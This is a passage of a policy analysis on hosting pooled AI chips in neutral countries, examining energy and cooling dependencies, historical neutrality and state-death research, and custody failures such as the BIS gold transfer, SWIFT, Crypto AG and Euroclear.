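If a host country imports fuel for its power plants, the supplier gains leverage over the data center. Singapore makes nearly all its electricity from natural gas, which it imports by pipeline from its neighbors and by ship. The UAE has its own gas but also buys some from Qatar. A supplier could put pressure on the data center indirectly by cutting deliveries to the whole country. The government would then have to decide how long to keep the chips running while homes lost power. A stockpile would delay the shortage, but gas is much harder to store than coal or nuclear fuel.

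Cross-border power lines can give other countries similar leverage over a host. Switzerland usually imports electricity in winter, Mongolia buys it from Russia and China, and Kazakhstan's grid is connected to Russia's. Paraguay shares its biggest dams with Brazil and Argentina, so it cannot run them alone. Canada's grid is closely tied to the US grid. Iceland and New Zealand have no power lines to other countries, so no neighbor can cut them off, but they would need more spare capacity at home because they couldn't import electricity when a plant fails.

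Power cables to other countries can be an advantage. Norway's cables to several countries let it import from one if another stops supplying it. Cables also give the other parties to an agreement a way to punish a host that seizes the chips. A neighbor that supplied half the power could cut off its share without using military force. But a hostile neighbor could also use that threat against a host that had kept its promises. A site with several suppliers, none of them essential, would be safer from blackmail but harder to shut down from outside.

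A power cut would also give only temporary protection against a patron that had occupied the site. The patron could bring in turbines and fuel, and judging by xAI's 122 days, it might need only a few months to restart a site of Maren's size. Fully restarting a site of several gigawatts would take much longer, although the patron could begin with a fraction of the chips.

Cooling makes data centers depend on water as well as power. In modern data centers, Ostrovsky explains, liquid runs through metal plates in the racks, picks up the chips' heat and passes it to a separate stream of water, which releases it outdoors. If the pumps stop, the operator has to shut down the chips quickly or they will overheat. A country that takes water from a river it doesn't control could face pressure from upstream, and Singapore buys part of its water from Malaysia. Closed cooling systems need less water but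 usually more electricity, an increase that seems manageable based on the Carnegie model.

Fiber-optic cables carry the owners' work to and from the site. An island usually depends on a few undersea cables. Mongolia's land routes run through Russia and China, and Paraguay's run through neighbors that also have leverage over its electricity supply. Cutting the cables would stop remote owners from using the chips and any inspectors abroad from monitoring them.

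A patron already inside the building, with its own code and data there, could keep training after the fiber was cut. Cutting it would stop the patron only if the chips needed regular permission from abroad to keep running. Without such chips, the cables are more useful to an attacker who wants to hide a seizure than to a defender who wants to stop one.

Outsiders also have leverage through spare parts. China makes many critical parts for large transformers, so a site that lost a transformer in an accident or attack might have to wait for Chinese suppliers. Keeping spare transformers at the site would be a sensible precaution and would cost little compared with the chips.

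### Chips kept running and chips kept switched off

These difficulties apply only to chips that are running. A chip in storage draws no power, and the warehouse needs only enough for lights, cameras and dehumidifiers. At 72 chips per rack, 2 million chips would fill about 28,000 racks, each about the size of a large refrigerator. With space between them, the racks might take up eight soccer fields. Iceland or Mongolia could easily power such a building, and so could a country much smaller than either.

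Many countries that could not host a running pool could therefore store the chips. Neighbors would also lose most of their leverage, because stored chips do not need fuel, cooling water or fiber. If a hostile country cut off the electricity, the chips would not be harmed, though the guards would need a diesel generator.

Nobody could use the chips while they were in storage. Storage would suit an agreement to halt AI development but keep the chips in case the parties later changed their minds. It would not suit a joint research project or MIRI's plan, which lets people go on using existing AI models. Stored chips also lose value quickly. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained with it. After five years in a warehouse, the chips would still work, and enough of them could still be dangerous,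 but their owners would have lost most of what they paid.

Chips stored in a warehouse are safer from a thief who wants to use them on the spot, because the warehouse lacks the power, cooling and network that a running data center has. A shortage of electricity is also an advantage in a host country that might be tempted to use the chips itself. Iceland, for example, could not power a tenth of the world's stock even if its government wanted to.

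It would do much less to deter the United States or China. Boxed chips are already packed for transport, and a patron could fly out the best of them in small lots while the rest of the stock appeared untouched. The patron might also have somewhere to run them. If the pool came from existing data centers, those buildings would still be at home, empty, with their grid connections and cooling in place.

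An agreement to store chips abroad would therefore have to cover the data halls they came from. Governments could fill the halls with ordinary computers, but a determined government could clear those out again. Removing the large electrical transformers would probably cause a longer delay, since replacements now take two years or more to arrive, but a great power in a hurry could take transformers from other users. Removing transformers would also be much easier at a few dozen huge sites than at every building that could hold a few thousand chips.

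## Has neutrality protected small states from great powers?

Neutrality has kept some small states out of great-power wars, but it has rarely protected one that held something a great power badly wanted and could easily take. A country hosting pooled AI chips might well be in that position, even if its constitution declared it neutral.

### What the law requires

Most of the law of neutrality on land is in Hague Convention V, which the International Committee of the Red Cross publishes as *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907). The drafters mostly wrote down rules that states already accepted. According to Refworld's *Hague Convention (V) Respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907), the permanent neutrality of Switzerland and Belgium helped shape those rules.

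The convention makes neutral territory inviolable. States at war may not move troops, munitions or supplies across it, raise troops there or set up military radio stations. The neutral state must not allow any of this on its soil, and using force to stop an intruder does not count as a hostile act.

Trade is much freer. A neutral state need not stop exports of arms, or of anything else an army can use, to either side, or close its telegraph cables to them. If it restricts any of these things, it must apply the same restrictions to both sides.

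These rules don't clearly cover data centers. Suppose the United States and China go to war while Maren, the invented island state, hosts chips from both, and the American owners start using theirs for military planning over the undersea cable. The 1907 convention doesn't settle whether Maren should treat the site like a telegraph cable, which it may leave open to both sides, or like a military radio station, which it must shut down. Cutting off both countries' owners would be safest, since that satisfies the convention on either reading.

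The convention also has large gaps. It applies only in wartime and only if every belligerent has joined it. It also creates no body to enforce it. A breakout could happen in peacetime, when the law of neutrality would not apply. The host would then have to rely on the siting agreement and on the United Nations Charter, which forbids attacks on any state, neutral or not.

### Belgium in 1914 and the neutrals of 1940

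Belgium had stronger treaty protection than most hosts could hope for. In 1839 Britain, France, Prussia, Austria and Russia guaranteed its neutrality. But the German army's plan for defeating France ran through Belgium, and on 2 August 1914 Germany gave Belgium twelve hours to agree to let German troops through. Belgium refused, as neutrality law required, and German troops crossed the border on 4 August.

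Britain went to war the day Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, and cited its guarantee of Belgian neutrality as a reason. In that sense the guarantee worked, and Belgium regained its independence in 1918, but most of the country had spent four years under occupation. A similar guarantee would be of little use for chips, because a patron that seized them could be using them within weeks.

Germany did not invade the Netherlands in 1914. Its earlier war plan would have sent troops across a corner of Dutch territory, but Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, dropped that part because he expected a British blockade and wanted a neutral country to import through. By 1940 German planners no longer valued Dutch neutrality in that way. Germany invaded the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg on 10 May, and the Dutch army held out for five days.

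Germany invaded Denmark and Norway on 9 April 1940. Denmark had signed a non-aggression pact with Germany less than a year before, and its government gave in within hours. Norway fought for two months. Germany wanted Norway's harbors for its navy and the port of Narvik for the Swedish iron ore that passed through it in winter. Britain and France wanted to stop these shipments, and the British navy had mined Norwegian waters the day before the Germans landed. Norway could have done little to stay out of the war, because both sides needed its coast and each suspected the other of planning to use it.

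Iceland is a closer match for a chip host. It was neutral, had no army and shared a king with Denmark. British marines landed in Reykjavik on 10 May 1940 because Britain feared that Germany would otherwise occupy the island first. The Icelandic government protested, but nobody fought, and Britain promised compensation and a withdrawal after the war. A power that is not hostile to the host can still seize the site if it expects a rival to do so.

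### Staying out by giving way

Sweden and Switzerland stayed out of the Second World War, partly by making concessions to Germany. In July 1940, with German forces in Denmark and Norway, Sweden agreed to let German soldiers cross the country by train to and from leave. They made about two million journeys over the next three years. In the summer of 1941, Sweden also let an armed German division cross from Norway to Finland to fight the Soviet Union. Sweden ended the transit in August 1943, when Germany was losing the war.

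The convention clearly forbids that kind of transit. Sweden's other major help to Germany, the sale of iron ore, was lawful trade. Most of what Switzerland did was also lawful. Its factories sold Germany arms and machine parts, its railways carried coal and other goods between Germany and Italy, and its national bank bought about 1.2 billion francs of gold from the German central bank. The Germans had looted much of that gold from Belgium and the Netherlands. In 1946 Switzerland agreed to pay the Allies 250 million francs in settlement.

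People usually count both countries as successes for neutrality, and for their citizens they were. But a chip host must also be judged on whether it safeguards the chips, which it can fail to do even if it survives as a state. If Maren gave a patron the use of 5,000 chips for "civilian research" to avoid an invasion, it would be acting much as Sweden did with the leave trains. The patron might then ask for 20,000. A frightened cabinet could find each step reasonable, and the agreement would fail without any fighting.

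Secrecy would make such concessions easier. Swedes could see the German trains, and many complained, but the public can't see a patron's work on a remote computer. Unless the other rival had its own way of knowing what the chips were doing, it might not learn of the arrangement until it was well under way.

### When rivals agree to leave a country alone

Pooled chips would be hosted in a third country by agreement between rivals, so the closest precedents are countries that rival powers agreed to keep neutral. Austria is the best example. The Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France had occupied it since 1945. They signed a treaty restoring its independence in May 1955 and had withdrawn their troops by late October, when Austria's parliament passed a constitutional law on permanent neutrality that bars military alliances and foreign bases. Soviet forces invaded two of Austria's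 neighbors, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but did not enter Austria.

Laos received a similar promise in July 1962, when fourteen governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China and North Vietnam, agreed in Geneva to respect its neutrality and remove foreign troops. North Vietnam kept thousands of soldiers there because its supply route to South Vietnam, the Ho Chi Minh Trail, ran through the east of the country. The United States withdrew its official advisers, but the CIA kept arming its own force, and from 1964 American aircraft dropped about two million tons of bombs on Laos. An international commission was supposed to supervise the agreement but could do very little.

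The difference between Austria and Laos probably has less to do with the wording of the promises than with what each side gave up by keeping them. Neither superpower needed Austria for a war it was already fighting, and one Austrian government controlled the whole country. North Vietnam could hardly fight in the south without the Ho Chi Minh Trail, and the Lao government didn't control the land the trail crossed. A country that badly wanted to win an AI race might, like North Vietnam, have to give up a great deal to keep a promise to leave the chips alone.

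Moldova shows that declaring neutrality in a constitution does little by itself. Its 1994 constitution declares permanent neutrality and bars foreign troops, but Russian soldiers were already in the breakaway region of Transnistria. Russia promised in 1999 to withdraw them by the end of 2002 and did not. Their duties have included guarding a depot at Cobasna that held about 20,000 tons of old Soviet ammunition. A great power that supplied guards for a chip site could similarly argue that they had to stay because the chips were too dangerous to leave unguarded.

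When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its soil, a more decisive asset than AI chips, but Moscow kept the codes needed to launch them. Ukraine agreed to give the warheads up, and in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. They called these promises "assurances", a weaker word than "guarantees", and none of them committed to fight for Ukraine.

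From 2010, a Ukrainian law also kept the country out of military alliances. It was still in force in February 2014, when Russian soldiers without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea. Russia annexed the peninsula nineteen days later. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Russia in response. Ukraine dropped its non-aligned status that December, and Russia invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

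It is hard to judge whether Ukraine should have kept the warheads, as some people conclude, because it would have had to break the codes or rebuild the weapons while Russia and the United States both pressed it to stop. The promise Ukraine received is more relevant to a chip host, because one of the three states that made it was also the most likely attacker. The United States and China would similarly be the main parties to a siting agreement and the ones most able to break it.

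### How often states between rivals disappear

Political scientists have tried to measure the danger across many more countries. Tanisha Fazal's *State Death in the International System* (2004) studies what she calls state death, a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. She used event history analysis, which estimates how conditions raise or lower the risk of state death at a given time. She compared buffer states, which lie between two rivals, with all others, and accounted for each state's power and alliances and whether the year was before or after 1945.

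*State Death in the International System* finds that buffer states were significantly more likely to die than other states, that violent state deaths almost stopped after 1945, and that a state's power was only weakly connected to its survival. The sizes of these effects come from Knowt's unsigned study notes on the article, which are a weak source. According to the notes, 50 of 202 states died, 35 of them violently. The notes also give buffer states about 2.4 times the risk of violent death that other states faced, and put the risk after 1945 at about 6 percent of its earlier level.

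Fazal explains this as a commitment problem. Each rival might be content to leave the buffer state alone, but it fears that the other will take it, and neither can credibly promise not to. Britain's landing in Iceland followed this reasoning closely.

By the definition in the study notes, rivals separated by an ocean don't have buffers, so no country would count as one between the United States and China. But countries that aren't buffers can still be taken over. According to the notes, Fazal also looked at the Dominican Republic, which was not a buffer by her measure. The United States occupied it in 1916, partly because it feared that Germany would get a foothold there. A large stock of AI chips could create the same fear about a country anywhere in the world.

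Conquest became rarer after 1945, which is better news for a host. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, writes that a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, and that about a quarter of all states were eliminated by force at some point. She credits the later change mainly to a norm against taking another state's territory by force. The norm needs enforcement, and Fazal points out that a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 but none formed to drive Russia out of Ukraine. Russia is much stronger than Iraq was and has nuclear weapons, as do both rivals in a chip agreement.

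About half the states destroyed by force since 1816 were later restored, but this hardly matters for chips, because a restored government could not undo the training runs an occupier had already completed. Iraq held Kuwait for about seven months. If a patron held Maren's 100,000 H100-equivalents for that long and got them working at once, it could complete about seven training runs of 10²⁶ operations before a coalition arrived, even if the chips averaged only 40 percent of their top speed.

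### Why a chip site looks like an easy target

A patron that wanted the chips would not need to conquer the whole host country, and seizures of small areas continued after 1945. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), the political scientist Dan Altman assembled new data on conquest attempts. He found that attempts to take whole states became rare, but attempts to take part of a state remained far more common than earlier studies had recognized.

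Attackers also changed their method. Before 1945 they often began a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and then tried to avoid a war, a tactic known as a fait accompli. They have increasingly picked places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where a seizure is less likely to start a war. Altman concludes that states hold back mainly because they fear war, and he finds little evidence that a norm about borders restrains them.

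The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), an announcement of Altman's book *Taking Territory*, reports that he has extended his count to 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024, and that the fait accompli has become the main form of conquest. It often fails, and many wars since 1945 began because a state expected its victim to accept a small loss but the victim fought instead, as Britain did after Argentina took the Falkland Islands in 1982.

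A single data center campus has most of the features that Altman describes. It is small, hardly anyone lives there, and a neutral host might protect it with guards rather than soldiers. The attacker could announce that it had no quarrel with the host's people and would leave when the crisis was over. The host's friends would then have to decide whether to start a war over buildings that belonged mostly to foreign companies.

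It would be unwise to apply his figures directly to a chip campus, because a state would have a much stronger reason to seize one than to seize most of the places in his data. A campus would be worth billions of dollars and might decide who leads in AI. By contrast, Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that a place's material value largely fails to explain why states seize it. States more often take territory to be seen taking it, and the motive can be to advance an officer's career.

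A chip site's value also gives the other rival a stronger reason to fight. A state may give up a barren island but refuse to let its opponent run a hundred thousand captured chips. I expect seizures of chip sites to be rarer than seizures of empty borderland, but far more dangerous.

### The neutrals that people forget

Arguments for neutral hosting usually mention Switzerland, and sometimes Sweden. Looking only at countries that stayed neutral successfully makes neutrality seem more effective than it is, so it helps to count every country that tried it. In September 1939, 21 European countries stayed out of the new war, not counting Italy, the Soviet Union and the microstates.

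| What happened next | Countries |
|---|---|
| A great power attacked or occupied them by the summer of 1941 | Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Yugoslavia |
| They joined the German side | Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania |
| They stayed out until at least 1945 | Ireland, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Turkey |

Six of 21 is a poor record, although a world war is an extreme test. The six also differed from the rest in ways unrelated to neutrality law. Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Turkey were at the edges of Europe, away from the main German and Soviet lines of advance.

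Many Swiss prefer to credit their country's defenses for sparing it from invasion in the Second World War. Switzerland called up about 430,000 soldiers in 1939, prepared to hold out in the Alps and mined the railway tunnels that Germany and Italy used. The mined tunnels are the most useful example for a chip host, because an invasion would have led to the destruction of what the invader wanted. But Germany never carried out its invasion plans, so nobody knows how much the army mattered. Norway, Greece and the Netherlands fought when they were invaded and were defeated.

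Being useful to both sides protected the Netherlands in the First World War and probably Switzerland in the Second. Countries that would not take German gold accepted Swiss francs, but they might have stopped if Germany had occupied Switzerland. Ordinary trade gives weaker protection. Fazal notes that in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, African and Asian states that had only commercial treaties with the colonial powers were more likely to lose their independence than states that hosted those powers' embassies and consulates.

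Luck mattered too. Early in 1940, Britain and France planned to send troops through Norway and Sweden to help Finland fight the Soviet Union, and to take control of the Swedish iron mines on the way. Finland made peace in March, which removed the pretext for the plan. If the Finns had held out for another month or two, Sweden might belong in the first row of the table.

### Neutrality since 2022

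Many formerly neutral states have since chosen alliances. Belgium, Denmark, Iceland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Norway all helped to found NATO in 1949. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland joined in April 2023 and Sweden, which had not fought a war since 1814, joined in March 2024. Both had already moved partly away from strict neutrality by entering the European Union in 1995, but their governments now wanted allies with a duty to defend them.

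Switzerland has stayed outside NATO, although it works with the alliance, and has changed how it practices neutrality. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*, it largely adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia after the attack on Ukraine. It also refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition on to Ukraine, saying it had to treat both sides alike in arms exports. Russia concluded that the sanctions had ended Swiss neutrality, and in August 2022 turned down a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow.

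The right-wing Swiss People's Party backed a popular initiative to write a stricter form of neutrality into the constitution. According to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026), the text would have made neutrality "perpetual and armed" and banned sanctions on states at war, except for United Nations sanctions and measures to stop others from evading sanctions. Switzerland could have cooperated with a military alliance only if it was attacked or about to be attacked.

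Swiss voters rejected the initiative on 27 September 2026. Fakti.bg's *Swiss Foreign Minister Ruled Out Rejecting Neutrality After Referendum* reports that 70.15 percent voted against it and 29.85 percent in favor, on a turnout of 47.06 percent, and that none of the 26 cantons had a majority for it. The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said that Switzerland would remain neutral. In The Korea Times' *Swiss voters reject tighter neutrality rules that would have curbed NATO cooperation* (2026), a lawmaker from the People's Party, which had backed the initiative, welcomed all sides' commitment to neutrality but said that the party would have to act again if the government adopted, for example, tougher sanctions.

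Switzerland's flexible neutrality has advantages and disadvantages for a chip agreement. The Swiss government can still join in penalties against a country that cheats, and it can plan a site's defense with its neighbors before an attack is imminent. But rivals can't be as sure which side it will favor in a crisis as they could under a strict rule, and China might no longer accept a host as neutral if the host punished it for a breach. The siting agreement could reduce these problems by listing in advance how the host will respond to each kind of breach.

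Business Standard's *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality in constitution* reports that Moscow urged the Swiss to vote for the proposal. If a country with frequent referendums hosted the chips, either rival could likewise campaign for a vote to keep them, expel them or change the hosting terms.

### Whether holding the chips would make a neutral safer

A valuable asset protects a neutral country if an invasion would destroy the asset's value. During World War II, Swiss francs were useful to Germany partly because Switzerland was independent, and the Alpine rail tunnels, which the Swiss had mined, would have been destroyed in an invasion. Norway's harbors and the Ho Chi Minh Trail through Laos were useful to whoever controlled them, so they attracted foreign armies.

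With today's locks, pooled chips are more like the harbors, because a patron could probably get them to work and neither side could be sure that the other wouldn't try. Holding a large share of the world's chips would therefore weaken a small state's neutrality by giving both rivals a reason to watch it closely, press it for favors and prepare to move first.

That could change if the chips needed keys from both rivals and the staff could ruin them quickly. Fazal, in *State Death*, allows for rare buffer states that survive because something limits their neighbors' resources or incentives, and these safeguards would limit the incentive to invade. The host could still be bombed, however. Britain had to occupy Iceland in 1940 to keep it from Germany, but a rival that feared a seizure of the chips could destroy them from a distance.

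Dividing the pool among several hosts would make each site less decisive, and a country with 1 percent of the chips should be under less pressure than one with half. But smaller sites are also more like the targets Altman describes, which an attacker can hope to seize without anyone going to war over them. The parties would need to agree beforehand to treat the seizure of one site as an attack on all of them.

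## Have small states kept safe what others entrusted to them?

A country that hosted pooled AI chips would be their custodian. Six cases since 1939 suggest that custodians tend to give in when a great power controls something they cannot do without, and to resist when giving in would harm them more than resisting.

The six cases can show how custody fails, but not how often, because they are not a representative sample. Most are well known because something went wrong, and a deposit that lies untouched for fifty years seldom makes the news.

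| Case | What the custodian held | Who applied pressure | What the host or custodian did | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fuel bank, Kazakhstan, since 2019 | Up to 90 tonnes of uranium for reactor fuel | Nobody so far | Stored it | No great power needs it |
| Bank for International Settlements, Switzerland, 1939 | Czechoslovak gold | Germany, through officials in occupied Prague | Transferred the gold to Germany | The order was formally valid |
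| SWIFT, Belgium, 2001–2018 | Payment records and access to its network | The United States, joined by the European Union in 2012 | Shared data and cut off Iranian banks | Its exposure to American law and banks |
| Crypto AG, Switzerland, 1970–2018 | The secrecy of its customers' messages | Nobody openly, since two intelligence services owned it | Sold machines that its owners could break | Hidden ownership |
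| Euroclear, Belgium, since 2022 | About €185 billion of Russian reserves | Belgium's European partners, and Russia | Froze the money, but Belgium resisted lending it to Ukraine | Belgium's fear of having to repay it |
| Nexperia, Netherlands, 2025 | A chipmaker with a Chinese owner | The United States, then China | The government took control, then suspended its order | Carmakers' need for parts from China |

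### A uranium reserve that nobody has fought over

The closest existing arrangement to a neutral deposit of chips is in Oskemen, a city in eastern Kazakhstan. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, keeps a 90-tonne reserve of low-enriched uranium there, the material used to make fuel for power reactors. The IAEA says the reserve could supply a large city with power for three years. Countries can turn to it if they can't buy fuel on the market, so they have less reason to build their own enrichment plants, which could also make material for bombs.

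The agency asked for volunteers after its board approved the reserve in December 2010, and Kazakhstan came forward the following July. Its Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen was a suitable site because it had handled nuclear material for more than 60 years, according to NS Energy. Kazakhstan also had a good record. It had given up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on its territory in 1991, and it accepts the agency's stricter form of inspection.

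Fuel from overseas reaches Oskemen through Russia or China, so the agency arranged transit through both before it opened the reserve. It signed a transit agreement with Russia in June 2015, two months before the formal agreement with Kazakhstan, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that China later promised safe passage in both directions. The Times of Central Asia reports that the agency also signed separate contracts with a Kazakh and a Russian transport company. Either country could still refuse passage, but the site would be cut off only if both did. Mongolia would need the same promises from both countries for its chips and spare parts.

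The great powers seem to have been comfortable with the plan for a nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan. World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank* reports that representatives of all five permanent members of the UN Security Council attended the signing in 2015. But the bank opened only in October 2019, almost nine years after the IAEA's board approved it, and that pace would probably be too slow for an AI agreement.

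AsiaNews (2015) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency owns and controls the uranium in its fuel bank in Kazakhstan, while Kazakhstan operates the facility. This division of roles would also suit a chip site. But Kazakhstan is also responsible for security, so if its government decided to keep the uranium, the agency would have a contract but no guards of its own to prevent it.

No one has seized the uranium in Kazakhstan's fuel bank, and there is little reason to. Kazakhstan mines more uranium than any other country, and Russia, China and the United States can all enrich their own. The whole project cost about $150 million for its first ten years, while a single 100 MW AI data center is worth roughly $10 billion in the Carnegie model. The fuel bank is good evidence that rivals can agree on a host and on transport routes to it, but it has never faced a crisis.

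### An order with the right signature

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, Switzerland, is a bank for central banks. Governments founded it in 1930 to handle Germany's war reparations, and they promised by treaty not to seize or restrict the bank's property. Czechoslovakia had deposited part of its gold with the BIS, which held the gold in its own name at the Bank of England in London.

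German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. Three days later, two officials of the Czechoslovak central bank told the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) to transfer 1,845 gold ingots, weighing about 23 tonnes, to the Reichsbank, the German central bank. Michálek (2017) writes in *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak Monetary Gold* that one of the two officials later escaped to Paris and confirmed in a letter to the BIS that they had acted under pressure.

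The BIS obeyed, and its officials said they had no choice because the instruction bore the correct signature, according to the Evening Post's *Obliged to Act* (1939). In its own history, the BIS says that the duress came to light later, but it is hard to see how anyone could have overlooked the possibility when the order had come from a city full of German soldiers.

According to the Bank of England's account of the war years, the request reached London on 21 March, and the bank moved about £5.6 million of gold the same day. Its staff were fairly sure that the gold was Czech and believed that the receiving account was German. By the end of the month, about £4 million had gone to the Belgian and Dutch central banks and the rest had been sold in London.

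The governor of the Bank of France tried to organize a protest. His British counterpart, Montagu Norman, refused because he thought political pressure on the BIS's president would be wrong and endanger the institution. The two governments were also in contact, but Hansard (1939), the record of the British Parliament, shows that the Bank of England did not hear about their exchange until 24 March, three days too late.

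Britain had frozen Czech assets in London, but its finance minister told Parliament that the treaties protecting the BIS prevented him from stopping the transfer. An immunity that governments had created to keep deposits safe therefore helped Germany take one. After war broke out in September, the British government interpreted the same treaties differently and told the Bank of England not to carry out any BIS order that might help the enemy.

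A chip site could receive this kind of order. If a great power occupied the capital of Maren, the invented island state, officials there could send the data center properly stamped instructions. The siting agreement could tell the operator to ignore orders from an occupied government and to get a second party's approval before handing over anything. A custodian with a general power to refuse suspicious orders might also refuse legitimate ones, so the agreement would need to list the grounds for refusal in advance.

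In 1982, Czechoslovakia got back its share of the recovered gold, which American pressure had held up for decades. The gold had kept its value, but a chip would be obsolete after the same 43 years.

### Payment records within American reach

SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels, carries the messages that banks send each other to arrange payments. It holds no money, but its records show who paid whom. For years it stored a copy of every message in the Netherlands and another in the United States. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed records from the American data center, and SWIFT handed them over in secret until newspapers revealed the program in 2006.

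SWIFT then added a data center in Switzerland, and from the end of 2009 it stored messages between European banks only in Europe, where an American subpoena could not easily reach them. The US government had to ask the European Union for access instead. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010, but in July it approved a revised one, under which Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each American request.

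The United States still got the records after the move, but Europe gained a say in the terms. Moving chips abroad might have a similar effect. A government that could once give orders to a company at home would have to negotiate with the host country, and other countries would be more likely to notice.

Access to SWIFT's network is separate from access to its records. In March 2012 the EU banned messaging services for Iranian banks it had sanctioned, and SWIFT disconnected about 30 of them. Members of the US Congress had been preparing penalties against SWIFT, but SWIFT could truthfully say it was obeying European law.

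In 2018 President Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran. The EU wanted to preserve the agreement, and it updated a law that forbade European companies to comply with the American sanctions. In November the US Treasury secretary warned that SWIFT could face sanctions if it served the banks on the American list. Within days SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks, citing the stability of the global financial system.

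The EU could threaten SWIFT with fines and lawsuits, while the United States could threaten the banks that own it, which need dollars every day. Belgian law no longer determined what a company in Belgium would do, even though Belgium had not changed sides and nobody had threatened its territory. The operator of a chip site could be in SWIFT's position if most of its suppliers and lenders were American.

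### A Swiss company with secret owners

Crypto AG, a company based in the Swiss canton of Zug, used Switzerland's reputation for discretion to sell encryption machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and Argentina. Many of these governments wanted a supplier that belonged to neither side in the Cold War.

In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, through a foundation in Liechtenstein. They arranged for many of the machines to use weak encryption so they could read what customers sent. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. Journalists reported the full story in 2020. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry then found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the foreign owners since 1993.

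Customers of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, trusted the firm with their secrets, though it wasn't a custodian in the usual sense because they kept the machines themselves. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the firm, so they could get at those secrets without putting pressure on Switzerland. A maintenance contractor or security software supplier at a chip site could also have a hidden owner, and might give that owner a way to use the chips without the site's cameras showing anything wrong.

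The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's machines. Either rival in an AI agreement would probably be just as suspicious, and would want to examine the contractors, code and hardware for itself. If the host refused these checks on grounds of sovereignty, its neutrality would be harder to believe.

### Belgium refuses its partners

Euroclear, a company in Brussels, holds securities and cash for banks and governments around the world. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU froze about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, about €185 billion of it at Euroclear. From Moscow's point of view, Euroclear failed that week to keep the money safe. Belgium resisted only three years later, when its partners wanted to use the frozen money.

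The European Commission proposed to lend Ukraine about €140 billion from Russia's frozen reserves, which Ukraine would repay if Russia ever paid reparations. Most member states agreed, but Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, blocked the plan in October 2025 and called it "fundamentally wrong" in a letter of 27 November. The Kyiv Independent's *Belgian PM raises stakes on Kyiv lifeline* (2025) lists his fears, including claims under a treaty between Belgium and Russia, retaliation against European companies and damage to the euro.

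Above all, he did not want Belgium to bear the cost alone. The €185 billion was close to a third of Belgium's annual economic output. He demanded "legally binding, unconditional, irrevocable, on-demand, joint and several guarantees" (Youboox, *'Fundamentally wrong'*), which would let Belgium collect the whole sum at once from any of the guarantors. In early December the Commission offered sweeping guarantees, but Belgium still called the risks potentially fatal (Liboreiro, 2025, *Von der Leyen pushes ahead with reparations loan for Ukraine*).

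Some of these fears were probably exaggerated. The Centre for European Reform's *The Ukraine Reparations Loan* argues that any legal risk dated from 2022, when Belgium and Euroclear froze the money, and that Belgium could withdraw from the treaties that worried it. A lawyer quoted in the Kyiv Independent thought De Wever's only reasonable point was that the other countries should share the risk. But a host acts on the risks it believes it faces, and Belgium would have been the first to be sued.

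On 12 December 2025 the EU adopted a regulation that prohibited transfers of the reserves. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the money will now stay frozen even if the sanctions lapse, whereas previously all the member states had to renew them every six months. One government could no longer release the money by refusing to renew the sanctions. A week later, EU leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine on the markets instead. IENE's *EU Leaders Will Loan 90 Billion Euros to Ukraine* (2025) attributes the failure of the original plan mainly to Belgian resistance. The leaders still reserved the right to use the Russian money to repay the loan.

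Belgium and Euroclear have since been under pressure from both sides. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay the Russian central bank about €200 billion in damages. Landauro's *Euroclear sues Russian central bank over €220 billion damages claim* reports that Euroclear sued the central bank in Belgium to stop it from enforcing the ruling. Euroclear lost a further appeal in Moscow on 22 October, according to Vedomosti's *Euroclear предупредил об угрозе оттока инвестиций из Европы из-за активов РФ* (2026). In the meantime, the EU had changed its rules to let European courts forbid claimants to enforce such rulings outside the EU.

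Ukraine also needs more money. In October 2026 the Dutch prime minister said on the radio that he wanted to "take that money", according to The Brussels Times' *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate*. De Wever, the Belgian prime minister, told his parliament he was certain the Commission would not revive the plan. In November Euroclear's chief executive warned that taking the assets without also taking the matching debt to Russia would bankrupt the company, according to Mediafax's *„Încă nu există o soluție miraculoasă”*.

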